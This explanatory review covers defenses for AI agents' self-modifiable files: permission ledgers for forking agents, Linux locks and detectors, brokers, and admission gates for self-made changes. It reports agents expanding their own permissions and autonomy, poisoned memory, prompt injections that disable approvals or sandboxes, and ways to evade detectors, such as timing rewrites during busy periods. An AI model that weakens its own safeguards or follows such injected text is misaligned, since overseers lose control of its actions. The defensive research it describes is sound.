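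A sequence of permitted changes can also have a result nobody intended. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a new dependency followed by a configuration edit, each acceptable alone, that together open a path to the network. They call this the main open problem of their model. The theorem also covers single effects but not flows of information, so an agent permitted to read a secret and to send messages could send the secret. Their work is purely theoretical and doesn't measure how often grants go stale or users would have to renew them. It also doesn't settle what happens when one agent becomes several.

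### An agent that forks and doubles its budget

Zhu and Wang (2026) address that question with a counterexample in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*. An agent may submit payments totaling up to 100 units and occupy one production slot, which lets one copy run at a time. It produces two improved versions of itself. A reviewer examines each one, finds it harmless and within the original ceiling, and approves it with the original permissions. Together, the two successors can now spend 200 units and occupy two slots, even though each approval was correct.

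Two successors can also combine their permissions. If one may read customer data and the other may send messages to outside addresses, together they can send customer data to those addresses, which neither could do alone. The checker can prevent this only if its description of the outgoing message includes where the data came from.

Zhu and Wang's solution is to treat the permissions as a fixed stock that an external ledger divides among the successors. For this the ledger must be able to distinguish two agents with identical files. They call each approved lifetime of an agent a generation. Leaving out a few bookkeeping fields, the identity of generation *g* is

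$$\mathrm{id}(g) = H\big(r, n_g, \mathrm{parent}(g), A_g, m_g\big)$$

where *r* is the original grant, *n* is a serial number that the ledger never reuses, *A* is a list of marks for *g* and all its ancestors, and *m* is the digest of *g*'s manifest. In the prototype, the manifest has eight fields, which include the code, the skills, the choice of model and the enforcement settings. It covers the policy for memory, but not the memories themselves.

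The ledger then enforces a budget rule over all active generations:

$$c_r + \sum_{g\ \text{active}} b_g \le b_r$$

Here *b*ᵣ is the original budget, *c*ᵣ is the total that all generations have spent from it, and *b* with subscript *g* is what generation *g* may still spend. If the agent has spent 25 of its 100 units before it forks, its successors can share at most 75, for example as 50 and 25. Only one successor can have the production slot.

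The prototype is stricter than the general model because it never lets two active generations have the same kind of permission, so two identical payment workers couldn't run at the same time, even with separate budgets. Zhu and Wang also require every successor to have exactly one parent, so their proofs don't cover an agent made by merging two branches.

### Replacing, revoking and rolling back

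Replacing an agent creates a different risk. If the system activates the new version before retiring the old one, a crash between the two steps leaves both with the same permissions, while a crash after retiring the old one first leaves neither active. Zhu and Wang's ledger performs both steps in a single transaction. Before that, it reserves the old version's remaining budget for the new version, and the old version can't spend any of it while the reservation lasts.

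They tested this by killing the process at 16 points during a replacement. The ledger recovered to the complete old state 12 times and to the complete new state four times, and never had two active versions or none. These tests only cover replacing a file on one machine, so a ledger spread over several servers would need its own tests.

Revocation has to reach descendants that nobody can contact. Suppose the company discovers that Tuesday's version of its agent was bad, but a colleague's offline laptop has a version derived from it. The ledger adds the bad version's mark to a permanent list. When the laptop reconnects and requests a protected action, the ledger rejects the request because the derived version's identity contains that mark. Revocation doesn't stop actions that never go through the ledger, and it doesn't reverse payments already made.

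When a successor replaces a good version, the ledger retires the old version without adding its mark to the list, so the successor keeps working. A descendant of a revoked version, however, can continue only under a new grant from an independent authority. Deleting the revoked ancestor from the descendant's record isn't enough.

Rolling back to files that someone has already approved can still be unsafe. If the system restores the old permissions too, money already spent becomes available again. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the underlying problem. In all ten trials, an agent restored from a checkpoint repeated an action it had already completed. Single-use approvals also worked again after being used, unless the server kept its own record of their use. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examines more broadly which facts that security depends on remain valid after a recovery.

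In Zhu and Wang's protocol, a rollback creates a new generation with old contents. It gets a new serial number and needs new approval, similar to signing an old plugin version again under a higher number. The ledger keeps the record of past usage. In one test, an agent had used 90 of 100 tokens before a successor took over, and the ledger allowed the successor only the remaining ten.

### How Zhu and Wang tested the protocol

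The evaluation has 32 scenarios, of which the ledger should allow 14 and refuse 18. Zhu and Wang ran each one through two command formats and got the expected decision in all 64 replays. Both formats feed the same ledger, so the second 32 replays mainly test the translation of commands. A separately written checker accepted all 64 records. It also rejected all 28 records in which the researchers had changed an important fact and recomputed the enclosing digests to make the record look intact.

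They compared the protocol with four simpler rules on the same scenarios. These are their own simplified versions and not tests of existing products:

| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions last as long as the session | 14 | Allowed all 18 violations |
| The new version must have an identical digest | 18 | Refused all 14 legitimate changes |
| Revoking an agent also revokes those it delegated to | 23 | Missed weakened controls, split budgets, overlapping versions and rollbacks |
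| Each successor must stay below a fixed ceiling | 29 | Missed copied permissions and two violations inherited from ancestors |
| Full protocol | 32 | None |

The fixed ceiling failed only where relations between several generations mattered. A company that runs one version of its agent at a time and rarely revokes anything might therefore get most of the benefit from this simpler rule.

The perfect score is limited evidence that the ledger would work in practice, because the researchers chose the scenarios and gave the ledger a description of each change in advance. For example, a scenario might specify that a code change is a safe clean-up with the same effects as before, and the ledger would then apply the right rule. In practice, somebody has to find out whether a change really is a safe clean-up, and the evaluation doesn't test whether anyone can.

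The prototype also has no public-key signatures and doesn't verify who is sending a command. It requires the proposer and approver of a change to belong to different controllers, which is meant to stop an agent from having its own copies approve the change. But it checks this only by looking up the declared names in a fixed list, so anyone able to send commands to the ledger could enter an approved reviewer's name. The proofs assume that a real deployment adds the missing authentication.

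Zhu and Wang also connected the ledger to two public systems whose agents produce modified descendants. One was the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. They made one scripted edit with its editing tool and restarted the edited copy as a separate process. The ledger let the new version act and blocked the old one. They didn't run the system's self-improvement loop, so the ledger hasn't been tested on the volume and variety of changes it would generate.

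### Exact matching and the cost of small changes

The row for identical digests shows the main weakness of exact matching. Exact matching caught every violation, but only because it refused every change, including harmless clean-ups and versions with fewer permissions than before. A company using it must reapprove every change, however small.

Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 certificate operations a year. Zhou considers this negligible, which is true of the computing work. But Zhou also requires a person or an organisation to explicitly authorise every change. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each update, that takes about 43 hours a year for a single agent.

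Zhou proposes renewing short-lived certificates automatically and letting a certificate accept a range of versions, such as every 2.x release of a search tool. Both reduce the work but weaken the protection. A certificate that accepts every 2.x release can't also fix the digest of the code, so a malicious release numbered 2.7 would pass. Automatic renewal has the same problem unless someone or something examines the new version first.

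The sensible choice probably depends on the file. Settings, lists of tool servers and start-up hooks change rarely, and one word in them can remove a safeguard. Exact matching adds little work there and would have caught `allow`. Memory changes in almost every session, so exact matching would make it useless, and a ceiling on what the agent can do is better protection. Harness code falls in between. An agent that rewrites its code every hour can't wait for a person to approve each version, but it could work under a ceiling and need approval only for versions that will get production access.

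A ceiling leaves more room for harm than an exact match. The company's nightly job deletes rows from the production database, so its ceiling has to include deletion. If a poisoned memory makes it delete the wrong rows, every action is still within its permissions. A tighter ceiling, such as a limit of 1,000 rows a night or a list of permitted tables, would reduce the damage but might also stop the job on a night when there is more than usual to clean up.

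### What the proofs leave to the deployer

None of the three models provides a method for choosing the ceiling. Someone also has to decide which files belong in the manifest. Zhu and Wang's proofs don't cover files that the manifest omits, so an agent could change its behaviour through such a file and keep its identity. Zhu and Wang also leave the deployer to ensure that reviewers judge changes correctly and that the ledger describes each action completely. For instance, a payment described only by its amount could go to any recipient.

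The most important assumption is that every protected action goes through the checker. Zhang and Zhang state this explicitly, as do Zhu and Wang, and Zhou's certificates protect a password only if the agent has no other way to get it. In the example, the nightly job starts with production credentials in its environment, so any shell command it runs can connect directly to the database. Even a correct checker would not detect this, because it would never receive a request. The company would first have to move the credentials from the job to a broker that checks each database operation, whatever code requested it.

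## Experiments with operating-system protection of agent files

The operating system is an obvious place to check file changes, because it handles every write and the agent can't easily bypass it. Chen and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology tested how well standard Linux security tools protect self-state at this level. The tools could block changes, detect them, identify the program responsible and restore the files, but they mostly treated harmful and legitimate changes alike.

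### Why identical writes get identical treatment

Chen and colleagues expected this, since a check that receives the same information, π, about two writes must give the same answer to both. For example, the operating system records the same event whether an agent deletes a memory file at its user's request or because of a hostile web page. Randomness doesn't help either, since a rule that blocks the deletions caused by hostile pages 90% of the time will also block 90% of the ones the user wanted.

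In practice, attacks and legitimate updates overlap only partly. Let *p*_A(*z*) be the share of attacks that look like *z* to the check, and *p*_L(*z*) the share of legitimate updates that do. A standard result in statistics then limits every possible rule:

$$\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z \big|p_A(z) - p_L(z)\big|$$

TPR (true-positive rate) is the share of attacks the rule catches, and FPR (false-positive rate) is the share of legitimate updates it flags. If attacks and legitimate updates look exactly alike, the right side is 0 and the rule does no better than guessing. If the right side is 0.6, a rule that catches 90% of attacks must flag at least 30% of legitimate updates.

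At the other extreme, some agents never edit their own persona file, so any write to it is suspicious and locking it doesn't disrupt the agent's work. Chen and colleagues conclude that a lock avoids disruption only for files that have no legitimate writes.

The information available to a check limits what it can detect. A reviewer that reads the changed text has more evidence than one given only the account, file, operation, size and time, although a false memory can still be plausible. The operating system's only good opportunity to detect the attack is when the agent writes the file. Once the harness has loaded a poisoned note, the note influences the model inside the agent's process, where the operating system can't distinguish it from any other text.

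### Twenty-three types of attack on one agent

The experiments used a stripped-down version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines. Chen and colleagues classified attacks by target (instructions, memory or configuration), by method (modifying, adding, deleting or denying access) and by size, from a whole file down to four bytes or fewer. They kept the 23 combinations that made sense for this agent, which covered 43 specific operations.

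The attack data consist of 55 runs. In 35 of them, hostile text in a user message, a workspace file or a tool's output induced the model to write the harmful change. In the other 20, the test program used the agent's account to delete files or change their permissions directly. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker already controls the agent, and they count only attacks that took effect, so the 55 runs don't measure how often attacks on a model succeed.

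For comparison, they ran the agent on harmless tasks from four workloads: programming exercises, research questions, operations work in which the agent manages its own configuration, and general assistance. They calibrated the detectors on 176 harmless runs and tested for false alarms on 60 more, three from each of 20 scenarios the detectors hadn't seen. Runs of the same scenario tend to resemble each other, so these 60 runs provide less evidence than 60 independent ones would.

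### Locking the files

To test prevention, Chen and colleagues tried six operations on the agent's main memory file, including overwriting it, deleting it and moving another file into its place. Making the file read-only didn't stop the agent from deleting or replacing it, because on Linux that depends on the folder's permissions, not the file's.

Three stronger controls blocked all six operations: Linux's immutable flag, AppArmor and Landlock. The immutable flag stops even a file's owner from changing the file. AppArmor enforces an administrator's list of what a program may access, and Landlock lets a program give up access rights for itself and everything it starts. But each also blocked an update that the operator had approved, because the agent made that update from the same account under the same policy.

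The cost of a lock depends on the agent's work. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues replayed recorded sessions and calculated how many legitimate writes to self-state would still succeed as they locked more files:

| Locked files | Attack types blocked | Coding | Research | Operations | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Persona and user profile | 9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
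| All instructions | 39% | 100% | 100% | 61% | 92% |
| Also configuration | 61% | 100% | 100% | 11% | 69% |
| Also the main memory file | 70% | 93% | 90% | 9% | 31% |
| Also the daily logs | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The coding agent wrote only to memory, so locking its instructions and configuration blocked none of its writes. The same lock stopped 89% of the operations agent's updates. The column of blocked attacks overstates the protection from plain read-only permissions, because the calculation counted every attack on a locked file as blocked, including deletion. The coding column is based on only 29 writes.

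For the invented company, this suggests locking `settings.json` during the day, when the agent has little reason to edit it. Memory is much harder to protect, because every workload writes to it.

There doesn't seem to be a replication of the study yet. The closest parallel is by Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, who tested a full OpenClaw installation connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and local files. Their file protection was an instruction telling the agent to be cautious about changing its memory and identity files and to wait for its owner's approval. They then counted how many attempted changes the agent still wrote:

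| Model | Attacks, unprotected | Attacks, protected | Legitimate updates, protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% | 16.8% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |

Without protection, all four models made every legitimate update. The instruction reduced successful attacks from 87.0% to 5.0% on average, but it reduced legitimate updates by about as much. Sonnet 4.5 accepted a slightly larger share of the attacks than of the legitimate updates. The agent made little distinction between attacks and legitimate updates, even though it could read the text of each change. The loss of updates may matter less in practice, because an owner could approve the ones the agent held back.

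The same tests support Chen and colleagues' assumption of a compromised agent. Without protection, attackers got false entries into the agents' long-term memory in 75 to 100% of attempts, depending on the model. When Wang and colleagues then tried to trigger harmful actions in a later session, poisoning raised the average success rate from 24.6% to between 64 and 74%, depending on the kind of file.

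### What the detectors caught

A company that can't afford to lock a file can watch it instead. Chen and colleagues tested established detectors and some simple statistical models. The table leaves out a few of the models:

| Detector | What triggers an alarm | Attacks caught (95% interval) | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any change to a self-state file | 87.5–100% | 32 of 60 |
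| Falco | A change by the agent or a program it started | 66.7–88.7% | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | An unfamiliar sequence of requests to the operating system | 100% | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | An unusual pattern of links between programs and files | 73.2–95.1% | 35 of 47 |
| Statistics for each workload | A write of unusual size or timing | 70.8–100% | 7 of 60 |
| CART | A decision tree based on the size and timing of writes | 41.9–90% | 3 of 60 |

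AIDE compares the files' digests and other properties before and after a run. It caught 52 of the 55 attacks. The agent changed its self-state in 32 of the 60 harmless runs. AIDE flagged all 32 and none of the other 28, so its 53% false-positive rate reflects how often the agent wrote to its self-state. An agent that takes notes in every session would trigger a false alarm in every harmless session.

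CART raised far fewer alerts, but it could score only 23 of the 55 attacks. It needs a write with a measurable change in size, so it can't score most deletions or permission changes. It caught 15 of those 23. Chen and colleagues don't count the other 32 as misses, because the method was not designed to cover them. But a company that relied on CART alone would have caught 15 of the 55, or 27%.

In the earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues used the per-workload statistics and usually failed to detect four of the 23 attack types in at least one workload. All four changed or added about a line of memory or less. In the operations workload, the method caught only 27% of changes of four bytes or fewer to existing memory, because the agent made so many similar edits itself. Attackers could also reduce the detection rate in that workload from 77% to 47% by waiting for a busy period to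 rewrite a large part of the memory file.

### False alarms in 10,000 sessions

Attacks on self-state are probably rare, and this makes even a modest false-positive rate expensive. As an illustration, suppose a company runs 10,000 sessions, of which 10 contain an attack, and the rates from the study apply. The expected number of false alarms is

$$9{,}990 \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

For AIDE, this gives about 5,300 false alarms and nine or ten real ones. An analyst would have to review about 560 alarms to find one attack. At five minutes each, reviewing all the alarms would take about 445 hours.

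CART would produce about 500 false alarms. If all 10 attacks were of a kind it can score, it would catch six or seven, about one for every 80 alarms. If the attacks were mixed as in the study, it would catch about three, and the analyst would review more than 180 alarms for each attack caught.

The samples are small, so the true figures could be quite different. The 95% interval for CART's false-positive rate runs from 0 to 13.3%, or up to about 1,300 false alarms. AIDE's interval corresponds to between 3,300 and 7,300 false alarms. Real attacks may also be much rarer than one in a thousand sessions, in which case nearly every alarm would be false.

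For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% or less. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector meets that standard would take about 3,000 independent harmless runs without a false alarm. The study's 60 runs are enough to show that AIDE often raises false alarms, but too few to show that any detector meets that standard.

### Detection rules in use

Security companies already offer rules for monitoring agent files, and they limit the number of alarms by alerting only on certain changes. Elastic's *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* (2025) monitors the configuration folders of about a dozen products, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenClaw. It raises an alert when a program that hasn't changed any files in these folders in the past seven days changes one.

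The rule suits cases like the npm worms, in which an unfamiliar program wrote to the agents' settings, but it is less suited to an agent that edits its own settings. If the company's agent saved a harmless preference on Monday, the rule would probably ignore its change to `allow` on Tuesday, unless the agent used a different program to make the change. The rule also covers only macOS and Windows, and only modified or overwritten files, so deleting a file wouldn't trigger it.

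Even so, Elastic rates the rule's noise as medium. Known causes of false alarms include software updates, editor extensions, and developer tools that download a project containing agent settings. Elastic tells analysts to get the information the operating system lacks by reading the changed file and, if an agent made the change, checking the agent's recent prompts and activity.

*AI coding agents are running on your machines* (Hernández and Lo Prete, 2026) describes another set of rules, which the security company Sysdig built on Falco for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. One rule raises an alarm when a program outside the agent's family of processes reads or writes the agent's configuration folder. It is mainly meant to detect credential theft, and it deliberately excludes the agent's own writes.

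A second rule detects command-line options that turn off an agent's safety controls at launch. The planted file in the Downloads folder contained instructions to start a second Codex session without approvals or a sandbox, which this rule might have caught. The rule would miss the same permission in a settings file, because nothing unusual would appear on the command line.

Hernández and Lo Prete doubt that ordinary behavioural baselines suit agents, because an agent's behaviour depends on a prompt that changes every time. In one session they recorded, a developer saw a single response while the agent's work started programs 64 times. Their rules instead try to describe specific forbidden actions. This avoids some of the overlap between attacks and normal work, but it requires knowing in advance which actions are always wrong, and writing to memory is not always wrong.

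### Knowing who wrote the file

Chen and colleagues tested whether provenance records could separate the cases that the detectors confuse. They ran tasks in pairs with the same model, tools and starting files. The only difference was the hostile text in one run of each pair. They combined several kinds of system recordings into a graph that traced each write back to a program and its ancestors.

They identified the writer and the file in all 21 attack runs they analysed and in all 21 matched clean runs. This attribution didn't distinguish the attacks from the clean runs, because the agent had written to its own files in both.

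Such a record is still useful when another program made the change. In NVIDIA's demonstration, for instance, it would show that a library wrote the instruction file. If the agent made the change, the prompt chains that Rajagopalan and Rao propose could supply the missing context, provided the agent can't alter them.

### Restoring the files

Recovery worked better than detection, as long as the backups were protected. Chen and colleagues restored the corrupted files from protected backups after each of the eight attacks they tried. They also tested attacks that tried to destroy both the memory file and its backups, and only backups the agent couldn't write to survived. Frequent backups in a folder the agent can write to may help after an accident, but they can't be relied on after an attack.

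Restoring files from a protected backup still loses some legitimate work. In the earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues simulated recovery for the busy operations agent. Restoring the files lost an average of 4 legitimate events when backups were made after every 5 recorded file events, and 35 when they were made after every 60. These figures assume that someone notices the attack immediately. More work would probably be lost if the attack were discovered later, because the agent changed at least one self-state file in 150 of 236 harmless sessions.

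Restoring only the poisoned file would keep more of this work, but the file may have already affected others. An agent might turn a false memory into a standing instruction, then change its configuration to match. Removing the memory would leave the instruction and the configuration change in place, so the owner needs to restore a set of files that are consistent with each other.

### A separate step for updates

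Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give the check more information. One way is to keep the files locked during normal work and unlock them only in a separate update step, when someone can review the changes. Another is to use a trusted broker, a program that runs under its own account and is the only program allowed to write to self-state. The agent sends proposed changes to the broker, which writes or rejects them.

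At 15:00, the invented company's agent would send the broker its change from `ask` to `allow`. The context would show that the developer had asked for help with tests and had not mentioned permissions, so the broker could hold the change for approval. Formally, the broker decides from π(*x*) and the context *c*, so it can treat identical writes differently in different contexts. The context has to come from the harness or the user, because a compromised agent could falsely claim that the developer had asked for the change.

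Chen and colleagues show that the operating system can provide the parts a broker needs, such as a lock the agent can't remove and a backup it can't reach. They tested existing tools rather than a broker, so their results don't include a broker's false-positive rate.

Prempti, a related tool from the Falco project, is already available for coding agents. It intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run and applies rules that allow them, deny them or ask a person. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) describes a demonstration in which it blocked an agent from reading and writing in forbidden locations and told the agent why. Prempti runs as an ordinary user program without administrator rights, so a company would have to make sure that the agent can't switch it off. It also checks only the tool call, so an approved shell command can start a program that writes other files. Falco's *Guardrails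 and Observability for AI Coding Agents* describes Prempti as an experimental preview and recommends combining it with a sandbox and a hardened system.

A broker also can't assume that a change is safe just because no attacker was involved. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw through simulated 24-turn everyday conversations and scored the resulting changes to its files for weaker approval rules, broader tool use and greater autonomy. With Kimi K2.5 as the model, ordinary conversations scored 4.52 on average, while matched conversations with one injected instruction scored between 4.03 and 4.64, depending on the type of injection. The agent had turned one-time requests into permanent behavior.

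The score measures risky changes to the files, not damage, and another model wrote the conversations. Still, the result suggests that a broker should check the intended scope of a request as well as who made it. Xu and colleagues built a reviewer that examines changes after each interaction and undoes dangerous ones. It brought the scores close to zero, but it had a high false-positive rate.

For memory, there may be an alternative to accepting or refusing a write. *ZoneClaw* (2026) lets an agent keep doubtful claims in a low-trust part of its memory, where they have little authority over later actions. In tests, this limited the influence of the claims an attacker wanted stored, which stayed in low-trust memory in 60 of 60 trials of one attack and 59 of 60 of another. The agent can still learn, and a wrong decision about a memory does less harm. This approach wouldn't work for the company's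 `settings.json`, because the harness applies whatever value the file contains.

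## Experiments with tests that a self-made change must pass

A broker can test a proposed change by running the changed agent on test cases, and accept the change only if the results are good enough. A check outside the agent that makes this decision is called an admission gate. In May 2026, the survey *Code as Agent Harness* still listed held-out regression tests, safety rules and rollback as future work. Several groups have since built and measured admission gates, mostly to stop agents from accidentally making themselves worse.

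### How the Self-Healing Harness admits a rule

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a gate for rules that an agent adds to its own instructions:

1. The harness scores the agent's work after every turn. If the scores stall or drop, it posts a notice in a workspace outside the conversation. If a closer check confirms a failure, it also saves the session as a test case.
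2. The agent reads the notice and writes a candidate rule, for example to verify the path before deleting anything.
3. The rule takes effect provisionally, because a trial can only measure a rule that is in force.
4. The gate replays up to three saved failures of the same kind and up to two protected cases. A protected case is a saved session together with the measures on which it scored well.
5. If the rule passes, it stays in force for future sessions, and the gate records the evidence. Otherwise the gate retires it.

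All scores run from 0 to 1. Let Δⱼ(*s*) be the change in measure *j* on case *s*, let *F* be the replayed failures and *P* the protected cases, and let *t* be the measure the rule should improve. The rule passes if

$$\max_{s \in F} \Delta_t(s) \ge 0.05 \quad\text{and}\quad \min_{s \in F \cup P,\; j} \Delta_j(s) > -0.05$$

A rule that raises its target by 0.30 still fails if it lowers any other measure by 0.05 on any replayed case.

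When replay is impossible, the gate uses a weaker forward trial, which keeps the rule if the original failure stops or becomes rarer over the next three sessions. This trial has no protected cases, so it can't detect side effects.

Letting a change take effect during its trial is reasonable for a rule about checking file paths, but it would be dangerous for the invented company's settings. If `allow` were the candidate, the three trial sessions could be three nightly jobs with production credentials, and the change might do damage before it was accepted or rejected. A gate for such files should run its trials in a sandbox.

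### What the gate rejected

Tayebati and colleagues compared agents with and without the harness in 16 matched pairs of runs. They used four models on AppWorld (tasks in everyday apps), Terminal-Bench (command-line work), and the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench (conversations that require tools).

The agents proposed 2,306 rules, of which the gate kept 1,244 and rejected 1,062. It rejected 383 of the 1,062 because of their replay results. Of these 383, 211 helped with the failure that prompted them but damaged something that had worked before, and the other 172 brought no improvement. A gate that tested rules only on the original failure would have kept all 211.

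Replay also decided 420 of the acceptances. The other 824 rules, about two-thirds of those accepted, were accepted through the forward trial without any test for side effects. They include all 70 rules from Terminal-Bench, where a replay would have required rebuilding the whole environment.

Even replay covers little. It uses at most two protected cases, and the harness saves a session as a protected case only if something in it failed.

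The average task score was higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only two. In the larger of those two comparisons, on AppWorld, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The share of tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts rose in 12 pairs and stayed the same in four. Gains in every pair are unlikely to be due to chance alone, although the pairs share tasks and each ran only once.

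The agents in the comparison runs wrote no rules at all, so these gains could come from the rules alone and don't show that the gate helps. Tayebati and colleagues haven't compared the gate with a version that accepts every rule immediately, which would separate the gate's effect from that of the rules.

Rules that pass one at a time can also do harm together. In one AppWorld run, the harness's advantage fell from +0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. A second check replays all saved cases under the full set of rules, but it could not have detected this decline, because it flags only drops of at least 0.05 on a single saved case and the loss was spread thinly over many tasks. The harness also raised total costs by 72% and made runs 1.7 to 7 times as long.

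### Correct, outdated and missing labels

A gate also depends on someone knowing the right answers. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) examines this in a simulated credit business. A screening agent flags or clears alerts about customers based on name matches and company ownership. Partway through, a supervisor reinterprets the rule so that fewer alerts qualify, and the old harness flags too many. Only the harness may change, so that a supervisor can review each adaptation as a text change. The experiment uses a simple program as the agent and a random search to propose changes, with no language model.

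The gate admits a change if it significantly reduces errors on past cases and turns at most 0.5% of the previously correct answers wrong. Akhtyamov ran it with past cases labelled under the new rule and again with the old labels. In a third version, the system had no gate and kept any change that reduced the errors visible in recent work:

| Check | Changes proposed | Admitted | Harmful changes admitted | Runs that ended with over 10% of flags missed |
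|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate with correct labels | 7,449 | 144 | 0 | 0 of 90 |
| Gate with outdated labels | 8,490 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 90 |
| Fewer visible errors | 5,353 | 550 | 309 | 49 of 90 |

The third version failed because analysts reviewed every flagged alert but only 5% of the cleared ones. The system could therefore eliminate visible errors by flagging fewer alerts. In one group of runs, it ended up missing an average of 80% of the alerts it should have flagged, while its false-alarm rate was as good as that of a perfect update.

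The gate rejected one candidate that stopped treating a formal designation, one of the five types of name match, as a reason to flag. The candidate removed 287 false alarms from the past cases, but it also turned 864 of 6,696 correct answers wrong.

With outdated labels, the gate rejected even the exactly correct harness 470 times, because the right repair looks like new errors under the old rule. A person therefore has to write the new rule before the gate can work. If that person gets the rule wrong, the system will optimise towards the mistake.

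The zero in the first row is weak evidence. Akhtyamov checked for harm on cases drawn from the same data as the gate's test cases and labelled by the same rule, so a change that passed one set would nearly always pass the other. The gate was also too strict in the hardest setting, where it blocked the correct repair in half the runs because the repair changed so many answers that random errors alone exceeded the 0.5% limit. Raising the limit to 1% solved this without admitting a harmful change.

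The company's nightly job has a similar imbalance. People can easily see when the job stops for lack of approval, but they may not notice for weeks if it runs a harmful command without approval.

### Why testing many changes needs an error budget

A self-improving agent may test hundreds of changes, and some useless ones will pass by luck. If each useless change has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 40 gets through is

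$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 87\%$$

Checking the results after every task and stopping as soon as they seem good makes a change more likely to pass by luck, since each check gives it another chance to pass.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, addresses both problems, building on Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. The first part of the answer is a test that stays valid however often the gate looks. The version by Wu and colleagues works like a series of bets on the new harness. The bettor starts with 1 unit and stakes a fraction λ on each task. If *X*ᵢ is the new version's score on task *i* minus the old version's, the bettor's wealth after *n* tasks is

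$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda X_i)$$

If the change is useless, the bettor has no edge, and the probability that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 1/α units is at most α. The gate can therefore check the wealth after every task and accept the change once the wealth reaches 1/α units, which is 40 units for α = 2.5%.

The second part is an error budget. The gate fixes a total risk δ₀ for the system's whole life, say 5%, and gives the *k*-th test a share δₖ. The chance that any useless change ever gets in is at most the sum of the shares. With δₖ = δ₀/[*k*(*k* + 1)], the first three tests get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the shares add up to 5% even if the tests never end. Sengupta uses

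$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta_0}{Z\,k\,\log^2(k+1)}, \qquad Z \approx 3.39$$

which shrinks more slowly in the long run. The constant matters, because with 2 in place of *Z* the shares would add up to 1.69 times the budget and the guarantee would fail without anyone noticing.

The drawback is that later improvements are less likely to pass. Wu and colleagues calculated that a change with a real but modest benefit, tested on at most 512 observations, passes 28.7% of the time at a fixed 5% threshold, but only 4.6% of the time if it is the tenth change tested. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, likewise conclude that the resources needed for verification and evaluation limit how far a self-modifying system can improve.

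Wu and colleagues tried their gate on a program that repeatedly adjusts the settings of a numerical method. Quick screening alone let in at least one useless change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The gate let in none but used about nine times as many evaluations. A separate 5% test for each change, without the gate's shared budget, also let in none and used fewer evaluations than the gate. The experiment therefore supports careful confirmation, but not the shared budget. In synthetic trials, the budget did reduce the share of runs that accepted a useless change, from 3–4% to about 0.2%, but nearly all the additional changes it blocked were neutral rather than harmful.

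Sengupta tested agents on 52 real software bugs. With only the harness gate switched on, the agent fixed 36, more than in any other configuration. But the gate had accepted no changes, so the agent had the same setup as the control, which fixed 29. Chance can apparently shift the result by seven bugs, more than the five-bug gain Sengupta reports for the full system. The full system ran without this gate because each round took about 90 minutes, compared with seven minutes for everything else combined. Sengupta also leaves open whether the guarantee holds when an agent's edits change the situations in which the system later judges it.

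Even a perfect guarantee would cover only the score being measured, so the gate could still certify `allow` if it made more nightly jobs succeed. The score may also be wrong, since a change can raise an automatic evaluator's score by altering the agent's style. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) therefore proposes checking the evaluator against a trusted procedure for every candidate, on fresh data that the proposer never sees. Lonkar also requires each candidate to meet fixed conditions on things like tool permissions, regardless of its task score. That rule could stop `allow`, but Lonkar has tested only the statistics, in a simulation.

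### Requiring that a change can be undone

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) adds a different condition, that a change may persist only if the system can undo it. This is harder than it sounds because the same undo procedure can work in one situation and fail in another. Suppose an agent sets a timeout to 60 seconds. If the timeout was 30 seconds before, the system must have saved that value to restore it. If there was no timeout before, the system must delete the entry instead.

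EvoUndo saves the relevant old values, applies the change, runs the undo procedure and compares the result with the starting state. It repeats this from many starting states. In the main experiment, the model got feedback on ten of these states but did not see the details of another 40, which were split into two groups of 20. The undo procedure had to work for at least 19 states in each group.

A language model produced 478 useful changes for 600 tasks, but 197 of them (41%) failed this requirement. When the model could use only a small set of undo commands, it repaired none of the 197 after general feedback about the type of fault, and 38 after detailed feedback about what had not been restored. With a larger set of commands that also covered files and the order of components, it repaired 180 after general feedback and 167 after detailed feedback.

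EvoUndo checks the agent's own list of what a change affects by comparing the state before and after the change, and it rejects the change if the list is incomplete. Sah and colleagues tested this with 300 deliberately incomplete lists and 300 complete ones. The check caught all the incomplete lists and rejected none of the complete ones.

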